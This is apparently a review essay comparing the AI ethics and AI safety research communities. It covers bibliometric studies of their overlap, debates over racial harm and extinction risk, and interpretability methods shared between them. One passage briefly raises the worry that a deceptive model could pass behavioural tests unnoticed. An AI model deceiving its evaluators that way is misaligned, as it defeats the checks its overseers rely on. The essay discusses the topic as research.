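Because researchers can use each other's work without writing papers together, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the text of 3,555 papers, leaving out 19 that had no full version online. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). They counted scores of 1 and 2 as low.

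| Group | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexisting | Low | High | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Confronting | High | Low | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Bridging | High | High | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |

Overall, 95.4% of papers did not engage with the other field. Most never mentioned it (75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers), and others mentioned it only in passing (21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers). Fifty-nine papers joined the two fields. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that people who fear losing control of AI systems overestimate how well those systems work.

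Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores don't measure refusal. A paper scores low on integration if it uses the other field's techniques "purely as methodology". A fairness paper that reduces bias with steering vectors would therefore usually count as disengaged, even if its whole method came from alignment research.

Results for the small groups are also less certain than those for the large one. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher agreement is not an independent check.

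Papers that discuss both fields tend to be about values and governance. Between 3% and 10% of the papers in the three rarer groups proposed work on transparency or interpretability, compared with 19% of disengaged papers, though the differences were not statistically significant after correction. The technical tools the fields share appear mostly in papers that don't discuss how the fields relate.

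### What each field studies

Silva and Oduro had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. It labeled 2,182 as safety papers and 4,226 as ethics papers.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Examine model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

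The figures in the first row depend heavily on the definitions. Silva and Oduro count general interpretability research as safety, even when it concerns toy models, and most research on social bias in language models as ethics. The 761 safety papers classified mainly as interpretability could all be among the roughly 820 that examine model internals. If so, only about 59 of the other 1,421 safety papers examine internals, or 4%, which is not far above the 2.2% for ethics.

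The same rules affect the count for race, because a paper on racial bias in a chatbot would normally have gone to ethics. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as a label in a dataset, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the effect of the rules, so they also coded the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its field. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the racial harm in safety terms. None of the 91 papers in the one safety category whose definition includes biased outputs gave race a substantial role. Sorting alone therefore does not explain the absence, although a study of abstracts misses papers that discuss race only in the body.

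Silva and Oduro defined "safety" narrowly, centring on highly capable systems, while Roytburg and Miller included general work on robustness and explanation. Silva and Oduro's later study included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, but Silva and Oduro classified only 27.3% of them that way. The two teams agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers. Estimates of the safety field's size and growth therefore depend on the definition used.

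### One project or two?

*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) was an early joint account of the two fields. It presents biased résumé screening, bail decisions and possible threats to human existence as cases of one problem, in which a system that learns from data does not do what people want or expect. In a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem*), Christian recalled seeing the two communities "colliding" in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants, both came out that summer. About half of the people he asked, including Dario Amodei, agreed that the two agendas were one project. Amodei told him that the problems were closely related even at a technical level.

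Christian's account fits the mathematics well, since a small parole classifier and a large language model can both learn the wrong rule from their training data. It is weaker on who decides what people want. A bail program could do exactly what a court wanted and still be unjust. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective serves.

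Silva and Oduro apply this objection to the idea of protecting "humanity". They draw on Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treated one kind of person, the white, bourgeois man, as the human being in general. It defined him against Black and Indigenous people, whom it cast as less than human, and used this to justify slavery and colonialism. On this view, a list of catastrophes shows whose well-being is taken to stand for everyone's. AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most have none for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. They argue that anti-Blackness has been catastrophic, because it reorganised land, labour and knowledge across the world for the benefit of a small elite, and that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who suffers, not how badly.

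Their counts show that racial harm is missing from safety research, but not why. The numbers would look similar if safety researchers simply left the topic to ethics researchers, and even in ethics only 77 papers (1.8%) name Black or African-diaspora communities. That division of labour is harder to justify when the safety measures themselves cause the harm. Several papers found that safety measures, including toxicity filters and alignment training, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers also appeared as ethics research, although the people who build a safeguard seem responsible for studying its side effects.

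Alignment researchers give different reasons for their priorities. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said the prospect of machines replacing people was a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination. Extinction would kill everyone in the groups that fairness researchers want to protect, and it could not be reversed.

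Another technical worry is that a deceptive model could pass tests of its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that models' abilities have grown faster than anyone's understanding of how they work. They say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough for the most serious failures.

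Roytburg and Miller describe how each side criticises the other. Ethics researchers argue that focusing on unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. Engineers object that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a system.

Few people dispute Tegmark's point that extinction would be worse than discrimination, but it doesn't follow that extinction is likely or that studying hiring bias makes it harder to prevent. The complaint about distraction also needs evidence that the fields compete. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, though, the ethics share fell to 4.2%. Funding and political attention may also have moved differently from paper counts. Most of the new safety papers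 didn't address catastrophe directly. Only 28 in six years were mainly about controlling AI, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although alignment researchers publish much of that work outside conferences.

### What has crossed over

Methods have moved between the two fields more easily than authors or arguments have. Erasure began as a way to remove gender from word embeddings. Elazar worked on both the repeated erasure of gender and the grammar experiments on BERT, so the method carried over directly. LEACE, a later method, erases any labelled concept, and its developers tested it on the biography classifier from fairness research. Removing a direction is now a common way to check whether a model uses a concept, as in the work on sentiment.

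Saphra and Wiegreffe report that a popular guide by Neel Nanda credited activation patching to ROME, a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. But two teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020, and one of them, led by Jesse Vig, was studying gender bias. A newcomer who relied on the guide would not have learned that the technique came partly from fairness research. The method was back in use there by 2025, when Sun and colleagues used it to study how a model represents race.

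Similar complaints followed *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling representations. Yonatan Belinkov, who studies language models' internals, welcomed the paper but said it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. His description fits the paper, which cites the 2016 study of the gender direction but does not present it as a forerunner of its own, very similar procedure. Shauli Ravfogel, who led the work on repeated erasure, also said that some of the newer community's findings had already been published.

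These disputes concern methods as well as credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the newer group repeated old debates about correlation and causation, and that its probes inherited known weaknesses. Researchers who followed the earlier literature would have known by 2019 that a probe needs a baseline and that deleting one direction can leave most of a concept in place. Acknowledgement of earlier work has since improved. Barez and colleagues' survey, which Elazar and Saphra co-wrote, covers the BERT erasure experiments and includes work from long before 2020 in the field's history.

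The two communities may have arrived at audits independently. Karvonen and Marks's matched résumés resemble economists' field experiments, while earlier tests of written reasoning relied on planted hints. Both designs change one detail and compare the results, an experiment so basic that neither group needed to borrow it. The hiring audit gave alignment researchers an example of an influence that nobody had planted.

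Steering has come closest to passing from fairness research to alignment research and back. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors partly to the arithmetic of word analogies, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had used to expose stereotypes. Alignment researchers developed steering to control honesty and other behaviour, and *FairSteer* and similar methods then applied it to bias.

### Proposals for joint work, and the case for staying separate

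Roytburg and Miller want fairness researchers to use interpretability tools in audits, and alignment researchers to use participatory design, in which affected people help decide what a system should do. Participatory design would help define the "human values" that alignment researchers want models to follow. Roytburg and Miller also propose benchmarks that require a model to treat groups fairly while resisting attempts to make it break its rules, and conferences where reviewers from both fields judge the same papers.

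Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list five opportunities for joint research. One is to agree on what an evaluation can prove. They note that ethics researchers complain about benchmarks that never define what they measure, while Levinstein and Herrmann complain that a truth probe may be detecting negation. Both objections concern validity, and a common standard would help anyone who wants to use a direction as evidence. Another is to study how safeguards interfere with each other. Reducing toxic language, for instance, can bias a model against marginalised groups. The other three concern who controls open models, failures that arise when many AI systems interact, and public oversight of companies racing to build AI.

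Different ideas of good evidence could keep the two communities from using each other's work. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less and to collaborate less across disciplines, although many of those interviewed criticised their own field's habit of reducing complicated harms to a single number. Most participants came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the divide may be larger among researchers in general. Lack of time, money and access to participants also made studies of people harder to do. Bo and colleagues want more of these studies, but they warn against "human-washing", or including them for show.

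Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on particular problems but do not want to merge the fields. Separate communities can follow different lines of inquiry without being forced to compromise, and confrontation can reveal whose evidence a field has been ignoring. Some disagreements are about values, and more data will not resolve them. Silva and Oduro warn that safety researchers, as the more powerful partner, could absorb research on race on their own terms. For example, a company might add a racial-bias score to its safety tests but give Black communities no say over what the test measures or whether the system should be released.
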